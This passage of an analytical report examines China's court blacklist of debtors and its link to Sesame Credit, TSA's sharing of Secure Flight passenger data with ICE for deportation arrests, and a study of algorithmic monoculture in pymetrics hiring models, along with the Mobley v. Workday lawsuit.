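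1. A court orders someone to pay, and the person does not.
2. The court considers whether the debtor is able to pay. It can allow a grace period of one to three months.
3. If it finds that the debtor can pay but refuses, it publishes the person's name and a partly hidden identity number, and shares the entry with other institutions.
4. When the debtor tries to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, the seller finds the entry and refuses the sale.

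Enforcing a court blacklist does not require a learned model or a score. Airlines and railways match buyers by identity card and passport, which makes them much less likely than TransUnion was to confuse two people with the same name but does not help anyone the court wrongly listed.

In January 2016 the court and 43 other central bodies, including the national railway company, agreed to restrict flights, soft sleeper berths on trains, stays in hotels with four or more stars, golf, property purchases and civil service jobs for people on the list. Other Chinese agencies keep their own blacklists, such as those for tax evasion and unpaid wages. But the travel bans belong almost entirely to the court's list, according to Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, who is quoted in *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (Backer, 2025).

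By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked purchases of about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019) gives a figure of 10.1 million blocked plane tickets for March 2018, so the number grew by about 17 million in 16 months. These are running totals since 2013, and the courts usually count entries, so a person listed twice probably counts twice. The ticket figures don't measure how many journeys people gave up, since a debtor could try to book several times and then take a slow train.

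### How the court list reached Sesame Credit

Sesame Credit connected its system to the court's live list in the summer of 2015. *Justice comes to virtual world* (Meng and Cao, 2015) reported that a listed person's score fell and that Alibaba's shopping sites stopped selling that person expensive goods. By 17 December, the arrangement had blocked 130,000 attempts to buy something online or take out a loan, and 5,300 debtors had paid, according to China Daily's *Credibility system helps execution of court decisions* (2016). More than 1,500 of them had owed the money for three to four years. In September 2016, the high court of Zhejiang province made its own agreement with Sesame, which would also pass the information to the financial institutions it worked with.

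An airline checks the list and acts on the result, while Sesame uses the entry as one input to a score. This difference matters after the debtor pays. China Daily reported that Sesame kept the low rating for five years after payment, though its effect gradually faded. A woman who paid in January 2016 could have flown again as soon as the court removed her name and the airlines had the update. But when the visa offer began in June 2017, the old entry might still have kept her score below 700, in which case she would have had to send Luxembourg her bank records.

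### Whether the list gets debts paid

The court argues that judgments mean little if debtors can ignore them, and that the list changes this. Defendants complied voluntarily with 57% of judgments in 2017, up from 45% in 2015, according to China Daily's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters*. Xi (2026) reported in *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* that by early 2026 the courts credited pressure from the list with making 18.85 million debtors meet their obligations.

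The list probably made some people pay, particularly those who had owed money for years and paid soon after Sesame joined. It is hard to tell how much it achieved overall. The courts were due to gain online power to find and freeze money in any debtor's bank account by the end of February 2016, which could explain much of the rise in voluntary compliance. The 18.85 million may also include people who would have paid anyway. Comparing similar debtors in places that adopted the restrictions at different times would give better evidence. This may have been possible in the early years, when, according to a judge in Hubei province, the system operated only in some economically advanced areas.

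A travel ban also has a closer connection to an unpaid judgment than a visa has to a Sesame score. Money that a debtor spends on a flight could go to the creditor, and Liu Honghui, a Beijing lawyer, told Meng and Cao that debtors who buy luxury goods can evidently afford to pay. One debtor, surnamed Gu, took 25 trips abroad and spent 300,000 yuan on travel, massages and gifts to game streamers, using his parents-in-law's bank cards because a court had frozen his own account. He bought plane and train tickets despite the ban, according to *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), so determined debtors can get around it.

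The argument is weaker for high-speed trains, which many people take to work or to meet customers. If a salesman loses contracts because a journey now takes all day, his creditors may get less. Some restrictions have also hurt people who owed nothing. In July 2018 a court in Hengshui, Hebei province, proposed that seven private schools refuse debtors' children and expel those already enrolled. Under a court guideline from January 2020, the restrictions should not affect children's right to education, according to China Daily's *China to give grace period to people on credit blacklists*.

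The Hubei judge also raised a constitutional problem. Limits on consumption may restrict personal freedom, and Chinese law allows such restrictions only under a national statute or the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of one. Supreme People's Court Monitor asks how fairly a court could hear a challenge to the penalties when the country's highest court had helped negotiate them.

### Debtors who cannot pay

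Punishing someone who has no money does not help the creditor, so the blacklist depends on courts distinguishing people who refuse to pay from people who cannot. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with unpaid judgments, 400 can pay and 600 cannot. If courts judge ability to pay correctly 80% of the time in both groups, they will list 320 people who can pay and 120 who cannot. More than a quarter of the people on the list would be there by mistake. If half of the 320 paid, the courts could report 160 successes, and that count would not reveal the 120 errors.

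In July 2025 the Supreme People's Court published nine example cases to help judges distinguish the two groups. In one, a debtor named Li owed compensation for a traffic accident and had tried to pay before falling into hardship. The court treated Li as unable to pay and resolved the case through a settlement and public aid. In another, a debtor named Di asked the court to lift the restrictions for cancer treatment in Beijing and elsewhere. The court agreed, and Di then travelled to Macau to gamble.

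Daum found that the cases left judges wide discretion to weigh a debtor's assets and attitude, with most attention to keeping viable businesses running. He had hoped they would set out a procedure for examining people's finances. Discretion let the court help Li, but a clear procedure would give debtors grounds to appeal if a judge misread their circumstances. This matters to people such as the owner in Caixin's *一位“失信”小微企业主的画像 折腾、自救与坚硬的现实* (2026), whose small firm failed in 2020 with debts of about 10 million yuan. He has since returned to China to start again and is still arguing with the bank.

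### Getting off the list

Courts added 2.457 million entries to the blacklist in 2024, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and about 2.34 million in 2025. Removals exceeded additions in both years, at 2.82 million and 2.67 million. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the Supreme People's Court, told reporters that the decline showed enforcement was working. The decline could also mean that judges had become more careful, because the court had been urging them since 2024 to use grace periods and avoid listing people who could not pay.

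Deleting a name from the court's blacklist does not delete it from every copy. In Jiangsu province in 2016, the central bank's branch handled nine objections to credit reports, most of them about court listings. The people who complained had paid, and the court had deleted their names, but the entries remained in their credit reports. Such objections took 35 days on average to process. Nine cases are too few to show how common the delay was, especially as many people may never have checked their reports.

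In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines for the whole social credit system. They require every penalty to have a basis in laws or regulations and to match the seriousness of the conduct, and every blacklist to have rules for listing, appeal and removal. Interesse reports in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that the same guidelines call for new blacklists in property, internet services, recruitment and energy contracts. A national social credit law could make the limits firmer, but China had not enacted one as of the January 2026 update to NPC Observer's page *Social Credit System Development Law*.

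Credit repair rules took effect on 1 April 2026. According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies by the law firm CMS, the rules sort bad records by seriousness and limit how long each stays public.

| Record | Example | Time on public display |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Loss of a licence, or a place on a list of seriously dishonest parties | 1 to 3 years |
| General | A large fine | 3 months to 1 year |
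| Minor | A warning or small fine | Up to 3 months |

After the minimum period, a company that has corrected the problem can apply for early removal through the government's Credit China website. The site's operators must answer within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. Once the maximum period ends, removal is automatic. These rules cover regulators' penalties and lists, while the courts handle removals from court lists. The 2026 plan for grading enterprises also requires private credit agencies to update their records after a successful credit repair. A similar duty for individuals' records would have helped the people in Jiangsu.

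CMS describes repair as removal, but the state newspaper Economic Daily says in *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) that repair never deletes the past. It only changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired", so a lender who can see that status still learns that something went wrong.

The central bank's credit database no longer shows overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,420) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. The limit applies to each debt separately, so four debts of 9,000 yuan could all disappear, but one of 11,000 yuan would stay. Borrowers did not need to apply, and anyone who still sees a qualifying record can complain and have it checked within 30 days, according to the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025). The policy changes only the central bank's database, so a borrower who is also on the court's list still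 needs the court to remove the entry before buying a plane ticket.

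## US airport screening data used for deportation

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collects passengers' travel plans to keep terrorists off aircraft. Since March 2025 it has also shared them with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to help find people to deport. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Some passengers have been met by immigration agents at the gate as a result.

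### What Secure Flight collects

Airlines used to compare passengers' names with government watchlists themselves. In 2004 Congress told DHS to take over, and TSA created a system called Secure Flight. The regulation behind it, TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008), sets out these steps:

1. Passengers must give the airline their full name, date of birth and gender.
2. About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends TSA these details with the itinerary, the reservation number and any passport information it holds.
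3. TSA compares each passenger with the No Fly and Selectee lists, which are parts of the government's terrorist watchlist. If it learns of a threat to a particular route, it may also search larger databases, including law enforcement ones.
4. TSA tells the airline to issue a boarding pass, mark the passenger for extra screening, or withhold the pass until the passenger shows identification at the airport.

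TSA first proposed letting passengers withhold their date of birth and gender. It later made both compulsory, partly to reduce false matches. The date of birth now also helps ICE identify people.

Some members of the public warned TSA at the time that Secure Flight could become a general law enforcement tool. TSA replied that it was collecting the data "only for watch list matching purposes". When one person worried that the system would lead to the arrest of people with criminal records, TSA called this "a misunderstanding of the mission of Secure Flight". It also promised to delete most passengers' records within seven days of their trip. It keeps records of possible matches for seven years and confirmed matches for 99 years.

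### How TSA began helping ICE

TSA was sending ICE a list of travellers several times a week, according to a summary in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). ICE could compare the list with its own database of people under final removal orders, which require them to leave the country, and send agents to the airport. The New York Times revealed the arrangement in December 2025.

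Accounts differ on how many names ICE receives. Aleaziz (2025) reported in *T.S.A. Is Providing Air Passenger Data to Immigration Agents for Deportation Effort* that the government was providing the names of all air travellers. In March 2026 the same newspaper described a narrower practice, in which TSA shared the names and birth dates of travellers it believed a judge had ordered out of the country. Under the first account, ICE sees everyone's travel plans and does the matching itself, while under the second, TSA appears to do at least some of the matching before it shares names. In August 2026, 29 Members of Congress (2026) asked TSA whether it sends data in bulk or selects records at ICE's request.

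Both versions describe list matching without mentioning a learned model. Rosanna Berardi, an immigration lawyer in Buffalo, called the method "simply a name match at a checkpoint". Border officials use facial recognition, which relies on learned models, when passengers board international flights. But nothing published shows that it selects the domestic travellers whom ICE arrests.

TSA and ICE signed a formal agreement in May 2025, about two months after the sharing reportedly began. The agreement became public in July 2026, after the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued for records. It cites the 2008 regulation as TSA's legal basis and lets ICE store the data it receives in its own repository. DHS blacked out nearly all of the appendices that list the data to be shared. *Federal immigration authorities targeting airports for arrests* (Barr, 2026) reports that the 16-page document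 limits the exchange to national security, transportation security, law enforcement, and immigration and border management. This limit is very loose because those purposes cover most of what DHS does.

### How many arrests followed

Reuters' *ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from U.S. airport* (2026) describes internal ICE data from the start of Donald Trump's second term in January 2025 through February 2026. In that period, TSA gave ICE records on more than 31,000 travellers, and ICE arrested more than 800 people after these tips. Reuters could not determine how many of the arrests took place inside airports, and it had no figures for earlier years.

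About one in 39 travellers whose records TSA supplied was arrested. A former ICE official, however, told The New York Times that 75% of flagged names in the official's region led to an arrest. At that rate, 31,000 records would have led to about 23,000 arrests. The official may have counted only cases in which ICE sent agents, or the region may have been unusual. ICE may also have checked many of the 31,000 people and decided not to pursue them, but the published data do not show this.

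Other counts of airport arrests do not show how many came from TSA tips. Documented's *Airport ICE Arrests See a 94% Spike* (2025) found that ICE made 94% more arrests at airports from Trump's inauguration to mid-October 2025 than in the same period of 2024. An immigration memo obtained by ABC News listed, without dates, at least 27 arrests made using the new tactic at airports in nine states. ICE sources also attributed the arrests to closer work with TSA, according to CBS News' *Reports of airport immigration arrests come amid increased TSA-ICE collaboration, sources say* (2026).

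The arrests continued into the autumn. In November 2026 plainclothes ICE agents pushed through a line of passengers boarding an Alaska Airlines flight in Seattle and took away at least two of them, according to *What could airports and airlines do about immigration enforcement?* (2026), a post by Papers, Please!, which campaigns against travel surveillance. Tubman's *ICE airport arrests spark outrage during busy holiday travel week* (2026) reported objections from state officials, immigration lawyers and airline workers.

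### What crosses in each direction

Passenger data from aviation security is used to locate people for deportation. An immigration classification, such as a removal order, also affects what happens to a person at the departure gate, although it is not evidence that the person would endanger a flight.

| | Watchlist check | Immigration check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping dangerous people off aircraft | Finding people to arrest and deport |
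| Compared with | No Fly and Selectee lists | Removal orders and, later, expired visas |
| Possible result | Extra screening or no boarding pass | Arrest, detention and deportation |
| Storage | TSA deletes most records after seven days | ICE keeps what it receives in its own repository |

TSA's seven-day limit offers less protection once ICE has a copy of the data, because the 2008 regulation leaves receiving agencies to follow their own published rules and the Privacy Act, the main federal law on government records.

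Passengers have no practical way to refuse, because an airline cannot send a booking to TSA without a name, date of birth and gender. By contrast, drivers could have declined GM's Smart Driver if GM had described it honestly. Airlines publish a notice that TSA may share passenger data with law enforcement or intelligence agencies, but a general notice does not amount to consent when the system is compulsory.

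Sharing the data could also harm aviation security. Someone who fears ICE has a reason to travel under another person's name, which would make the watchlist check less reliable. Airport identity checks make this difficult, and there is no evidence that it has become common. People are more likely to stop flying, and lawyers are already warning clients about domestic trips.

### The legal dispute

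The government argues that sharing data within one department is lawful and not new. Ha Nguyen McNeill, then TSA's acting head, told a House committee in January 2026 that the agency was "within our authorities" to share information inside DHS for national security. DHS said it wanted to stop people who are in the country illegally from flying, except to leave.

The 2008 regulation gives this position some support. TSA wrote that it collected the data only for watchlist matching, but also that it could share information with "external organizations" for law enforcement or immigration purposes. It is unclear whether ICE counts as external, but it would be strange if TSA could share data with an immigration agency outside DHS but not with the one inside it. The Privacy Act also generally lets officials use their own agency's records when their duties require it, which helps the government if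 DHS counts as a single agency.

Critics have a stronger argument about purpose, because Congress created the system to stop terrorists and TSA defended compulsory collection by stressing how narrowly it would use the data. The word "immigration" does appear in the regulation, but a passenger in 2008 would hardly have concluded that booking a domestic flight could lead to a deportation arrest. In terms of contextual integrity, the new data flow departs from what passengers expected when they supplied the data, even if a court would allow it.

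That finding leaves open whether the practice is justified. A removal order is an official decision, and ICE could already arrest the person named in it at home. Finding them through a booking may take fewer agents than watching a house, and someone who has passed a security checkpoint is unlikely to be armed. But the same reasoning would justify using almost any compulsory record to find people, including tax returns. American Oversight separately obtained a copy of an agreement requiring the IRS to share taxpayer information with ICE.

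McNeill's testimony is harder to defend. States Newsroom's *TSA shares passengers’ personal information with immigration enforcement, documents show* (2026) reports that when Representative Dan Goldman asked about an agreement to check whether passengers had deportation orders, McNeill answered, "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information." McNeill may have meant that TSA does the comparison and reports only the matches. Even then, TSA would be sending ICE information about the matched travellers, and the agreement provides for ICE to store it. David Cummins declined at his confirmation hearing to commit to giving details, and the Senate confirmed him as TSA's head on 30 July 2026. American Oversight then asked him to explain the apparent contradiction.

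### People whose status is unsettled

By July 2026 ICE had extended the airport arrests from people with removal orders to people with expired visas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). Many of them had work permits or were waiting for decisions on permanent residence. The arrests had occurred in at least 15 airports.

This change makes the lists less reliable as a basis for arrest, because a removal order records a decision in a particular person's case, whereas an official often has to work out from several records whether someone has overstayed. VI Consortium's *ICE Expands Airport Arrests Using TSA Passenger Data* (2026) explains that a visa's expiry date does not by itself determine how long its holder may stay. That usually depends on the date on a separate arrival record, Form I-94, though some people may stay for as long as they keep a particular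 status, such as student. A timely application to extend or change status can also affect someone's position while they wait, but the immigration service says a pending application or a work permit does not necessarily make a person's presence lawful.

Suppose a woman's visa expires in March, her I-94 arrival record allows her to stay until September, and she applies for an extension in August. A system that checked only the visa would wrongly flag her in April as having overstayed. If her application were still pending in October, even a system with every date correct could not determine whether she had overstayed, because DHS and her lawyer might disagree about what a pending application allows.

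Some airport detentions have involved disputes over the traveler's immigration status. On 20 July 2026, ICE detained an Ecuadorian woman as she prepared to fly from Denver to Oakland. DHS said she had overstayed, while her lawyer said she had filed the required paperwork and had a valid work permit. On 30 October, ICE arrested a Colombian student from the University of California, Berkeley, at San Francisco airport. She had an asylum case pending, but DHS said she had no legal immigration status. Reuters also reported that immigration authorities detained an Irish couple in 2025 who were trying to fly home from a holiday in Florida. The couple had lived in the United States for more than 20 years and had applied for permanent residence. The government deported the couple. Their children, aged 7 and 10, stayed with adult siblings.

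ICE could reduce factual mistakes by checking each person's arrival record and pending applications before sending agents, much as HMRC staff checked for UK employment in their pilot. Like ICE, the immigration service that handles many of those applications is part of DHS. The check would have helped the woman in April, but it would not help people whom DHS intends to arrest despite a pending application, because they dispute the policy itself.

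### Wrong matches and ways to correct them

No one has published an error rate for the matching. Comparing birth dates as well as names should avoid most of the false matches that TransUnion's name-only alerts produced, but it cannot detect an outdated immigration record.

A few cases suggest that ICE has stopped the wrong people at airports, but none clearly shows that TSA's data caused the mistake. The members of Congress wrote that agents in Atlanta handcuffed a US citizen and pinned him against a wall after he told them he was a citizen. The news site Documented reported that ICE arrested a woman at LaGuardia whose lawyer confirmed her lawful status, moved her through three detention centres in ten days, and then released her. In Las Vegas, agents tackled an Australian man but left before completing the arrest, and local police removed his handcuff after finding no outstanding warrant.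 ICE arrested him in Los Angeles the next day and alleged that he had overstayed. The lack of a warrant does not show a wrong match, because overstaying is generally a civil violation.

DHS has a redress programme for travellers whom Secure Flight confuses with someone on a watchlist. It can give them a number to enter in future bookings, which helps TSA tell them apart from the listed person. The number might help with a mistaken identity, but it cannot cancel a removal order or decide an asylum claim. If ICE relied on a stored copy of an order that a judge had since reopened, someone would have to correct ICE's copy as well as the court record.

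Travellers also cannot find out whether TSA has shared their data. The Privacy Act normally entitles people to a list of such disclosures, but TSA has exempted Secure Flight records from this requirement, according to *When you fly, you fly with ICE* (Papers, Please!, 2026). An affected passenger may learn of the sharing only when agents arrive.

### Court cases and the bill in Congress

No court appears to have ruled on whether TSA may share Secure Flight data with ICE. American Oversight has sued only to obtain records. Papers, Please! reports that no airline has challenged TSA's demand for passenger data, and argues that travellers probably could not. Under the "third-party doctrine", people often lose constitutional protection for information they have given to a company. Airports have also been cautious. A spokesperson for Seattle's airport said that an airport that kept immigration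 agents out could lose its federal grants.

Courts have reached different results in cases about other government data. In 2026 Judge Anthony Trenga in Virginia temporarily stopped an association of state licensing agencies from giving the federal transport department about 17 million commercial drivers' records. He found that the department wanted the records largely for immigration enforcement, and that a legal exception for the department's own work did not allow it to pass them on. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that another federal judge struck down a policy of checking voter rolls against immigration databases. But a judge in New York refused to block the health department from sharing aid recipients' information with DHS, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing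 Of Aid Recipients' Info*. A challenge to the TSA agreement would probably be harder to win than the drivers' case, since TSA already holds the data and its regulation mentions immigration.

Congress could settle the question by changing the law. On 4 August 2026, Representative Rashida Tlaib announced the No TSA Data for ICE Act, with 25 cosponsors. The bill would stop TSA and ICE from working together on deportations, according to her office's *Rep. Tlaib introduces bill to stop data sharing between TSA and ICE* (2026).

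The bill would also bar DHS from punishing critics by removing them from PreCheck and Global Entry, which give approved travellers faster screening. *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026) describes a lawsuit by people who say this happened to them after they observed immigration agents. If they are right, DHS used a judgment about their conduct at protests or arrests to decide how they pass through an airport. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber and will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

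## One vendor's hiring models used by 156 employers

Employers that buy screening software from the same vendor can all reject the same applicant without exchanging any information, whereas TSA has to send ICE a traveller's details before agents can act on them. Researchers worry that algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms, leads to systemic rejection, where a person is rejected everywhere they apply. Outcome homogenization is a broader term for the extent to which the same people get the same bad outcome from every decision-maker.

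Most early work on monoculture was theoretical, because a single employer cannot see what happens to its applicants elsewhere and vendors rarely open their records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed before publication, but it could not veto the findings.

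### How pymetrics screens applicants

The system works in five steps:

1. The employer picks at least 50 people who already do the job, and they play the games.
2. pymetrics trains a model to tell these employees' play from that of random people in its database.
3. The employer sends applicants to pymetrics, where they play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, altruism and planning.
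4. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 means "do not recommend".
5. The employer decides whom to interview.

The model therefore learns how closely an applicant resembles current staff. This may predict performance poorly, because the comparison group is random players rather than people who did the job badly.

On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a typical position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could have read them all. But they had no records of the employers' final decisions, and some employers used finer grades than yes or no. Earlier research on smaller applicant pools found that people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. In this study, systemic rejection means failing every pymetrics screen, so the count probably overstates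 how many people were turned away by every employer they applied to.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position. pymetrics stores measurements of how each person played and reuses them if the person applies to another of its clients within 330 days. Nobody may replay the games during that time. If a woman plays badly in January because she has flu, a different employer's model would score her on the same results in November. Both employers use the results for hiring, so this reuse is easier to defend than GM's sale of driving data to insurers. But she played the games for the first employer, and might reasonably expect another chance with the second.

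### The independence baseline

Some people are rejected for every position they apply to by chance, so the researchers estimated how often that would happen if the decisions were independent. Their baseline keeps each position's actual recommendation rate but treats one person's applications to three positions as if they came from three different people.

Suppose the models recommend 70%, 60% and 50% of applicants for three positions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of being rejected for all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Adding up the other combinations gives the chances of one, two or three recommendations. The result is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success. For the baseline, the researchers calculate this distribution for each applicant's own set of positions and take the average.

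The table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which all three models rank applicants in the same order and differ only in their cutoffs.

| Recommendations from three positions | Independent decisions | Identical rankings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 30% |
| One | 29% | 10% |
| Two | 44% | 10% |
| Three | 21% | 50% |

The share of applicants recommended for each position is the same in both columns, but when the rankings are identical, applicants are five times as likely to be rejected everywhere. They are also more than twice as likely to be recommended everywhere, so a monoculture helps some applicants and harms others.

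### What happened to repeat applicants

Bommasani and colleagues found that systemic rejection was more common than the baseline predicted, whatever number of applications they examined. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten.

The second figure is based on very few people. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, and just 522 applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. That is still far more than chance would produce. If every position independently rejected half its applicants, about 0.1% of the 522, or fewer than one person, would be rejected from all ten. The group that applied to four positions is much larger, at 35,712 people, and about 3,600 of them were rejected from all four.

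The researchers found 42 models used by more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair got the same score from each if pymetrics used the same stored results. But very few people applied to two employers with the same model, so this explains little of the excess. Most of it must come from a form of shared training, in which different models have much in common, including the games, the stored results and the database of random players.

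The raw records could exaggerate the effect in two ways. People who keep failing have more reason to keep applying, so those with ten applications may include unusually many who had already failed several times. Ten applications could also involve fewer than ten employers or models. Pymetrics had only 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so someone who applied repeatedly to one company could have been assessed by the same model each time.

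### Scoring the same people with 495 models

A simulation avoids both problems. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models, regardless of which jobs they had applied for. Because the company's systems had changed over the years, only 939 of the applicants had usable results.

No one failed every model. The least successful person got recommendations from 52 of them, or about 11%. Someone with those odds who applied to ten positions with different models, chosen at random, would still fail all ten about a third of the time. Many of those 52 models might also be for jobs that the person could not do or would have to move abroad to take.

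For a more realistic test, the researchers limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced. This gave each person an average of 145 models, compared with 1.23 in reality. They then drew different numbers of models at random from each person's set. Ten applications would have been enough to bring systemic rejection below 0.1% if the models' decisions were independent, but with the actual scores it took 25. A recommendation still only meant that the application went to a recruiter.

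### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues argue that ordinary hiring does not produce this pattern. They reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Some companies probably used screening software, but there is no reason to think they all used the same vendor. The economists sent no résumé unchanged to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal traits, such as race, gender and club memberships, as coming from one person.

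| Applications per fictitious person | No callbacks, if independent | No callbacks, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The baseline fits well, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two columns. The raw rates are not much better than at pymetrics, since 3.2% of the fictitious people with ten applications got no callbacks. But employers called back only about a quarter of these applications, so many people would be expected to get none even if the decisions were unrelated.

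This comparison is limited evidence about monoculture. Kline, Rose and Walters wanted to measure discrimination, so they made the rest of each fictitious applicant's résumé equally appealing to employers. Real applicants differ consistently in skill and experience, and many employers will notice weak qualifications even if each one reads the application separately. The good fit shows that callbacks for artificially similar people were close to independent, but not how often separate employers would all reject the same real person.

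### A shared error or a real trait

Suppose half of all applicants have a skill that every employer needs. Each employer rejects 20% of the people who have it and 64% of those who don't, and the employers share no software and make their mistakes independently. The overall rejection rate is 42%, about the same as in the pymetrics records. Among people who apply to four of these employers, all four would reject 8.5%, compared with the baseline's 3%. That is close to the 10% in the pymetrics records, even though the example has no monoculture.

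The study cannot rule out this explanation, because it has no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people who could do the job. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this. The pymetrics models tended to reject the same people, which would happen whether they shared an error or accurately tested for a useful trait.

The 330-day rule makes it possible to compare people who apply for another job just before their stored results expire with people who apply just after and have to play the games again. If the second group's outcomes were much less alike from one application to the next, many of the repeated rejections would be due to how someone happened to play on one day. If they were equally alike, the games would be measuring something stable, though it might have nothing to do with the work. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to follow the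 job performance of people whom employers hired despite a low score.

The right correction depends on the answer. An earlier retake would help the woman who had flu, but not a man who normally plays differently from current staff for reasons unrelated to the job. He would benefit more if employers read a random sample of the applications the model did not recommend, which would also give them the evidence about performance they now lack.

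US regulators, like a single employer, cannot see this problem, because the workforce figures they collect from companies do not track individual applicants across employers. The researchers therefore recommend that agencies seek data from the vendors, which hold records of the same people across many companies.

Combining those records can also hide racial disparities in individual positions. Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate can prompt a discrimination inquiry if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes this test. When positions were tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants, even though pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model. About a quarter of Black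 applicants' applications went to positions that failed. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and a failed test does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against another vendor, Workday, is testing who is responsible when screening software disadvantages a group of applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree who has anxiety and depression. According to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

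Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. His remaining federal claims rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday replied that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024 because federal law counts an employer's "agent" as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency because he had not shown that it finds workers for its customers.

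Lin gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so if agents could not be held liable, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She distinguished this from an employer that uses a spreadsheet to reject everyone above a certain age, because the spreadsheet's maker has no part in that decision.

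This rule puts responsibility on the company best able to fix a shared model, but it does little for people who fail everywhere for reasons unrelated to a protected trait. If a model marks down cautious players of every race and age equally, a cautious applicant has no discrimination claim, however many employers use the model.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. The District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as one policy that affected them all, although employers could switch its features on or off. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and Lin left it to Workday to show later that its system did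 not work uniformly. Treating the system as one policy makes it easier for applicants to sue together, but the pymetrics figures suggest that it could also hurt them, because a combined analysis may miss disparities in particular jobs.

Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics assessments. Workday's lawyers told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. The pymetrics study did not test Workday's own models, so its results are not evidence against them.

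The applicants have had trouble getting the kind of data used in that study. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records, because its contracts say that the customers own them. The ruling also kept Workday's bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). In July the court found that Workday did not possess the applicant records either, although they are stored on its servers (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, 2026). The applicants may still be able to subpoena employers, but only one company at a time.

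Lin's other rulings in the summer of 2026 mostly favoured the applicants. On 22 June she let applicants who live outside California sue under that state's law, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. Under this law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, but dismissed one on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In a ruling reported on 6 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

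No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday says the tools evaluate only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

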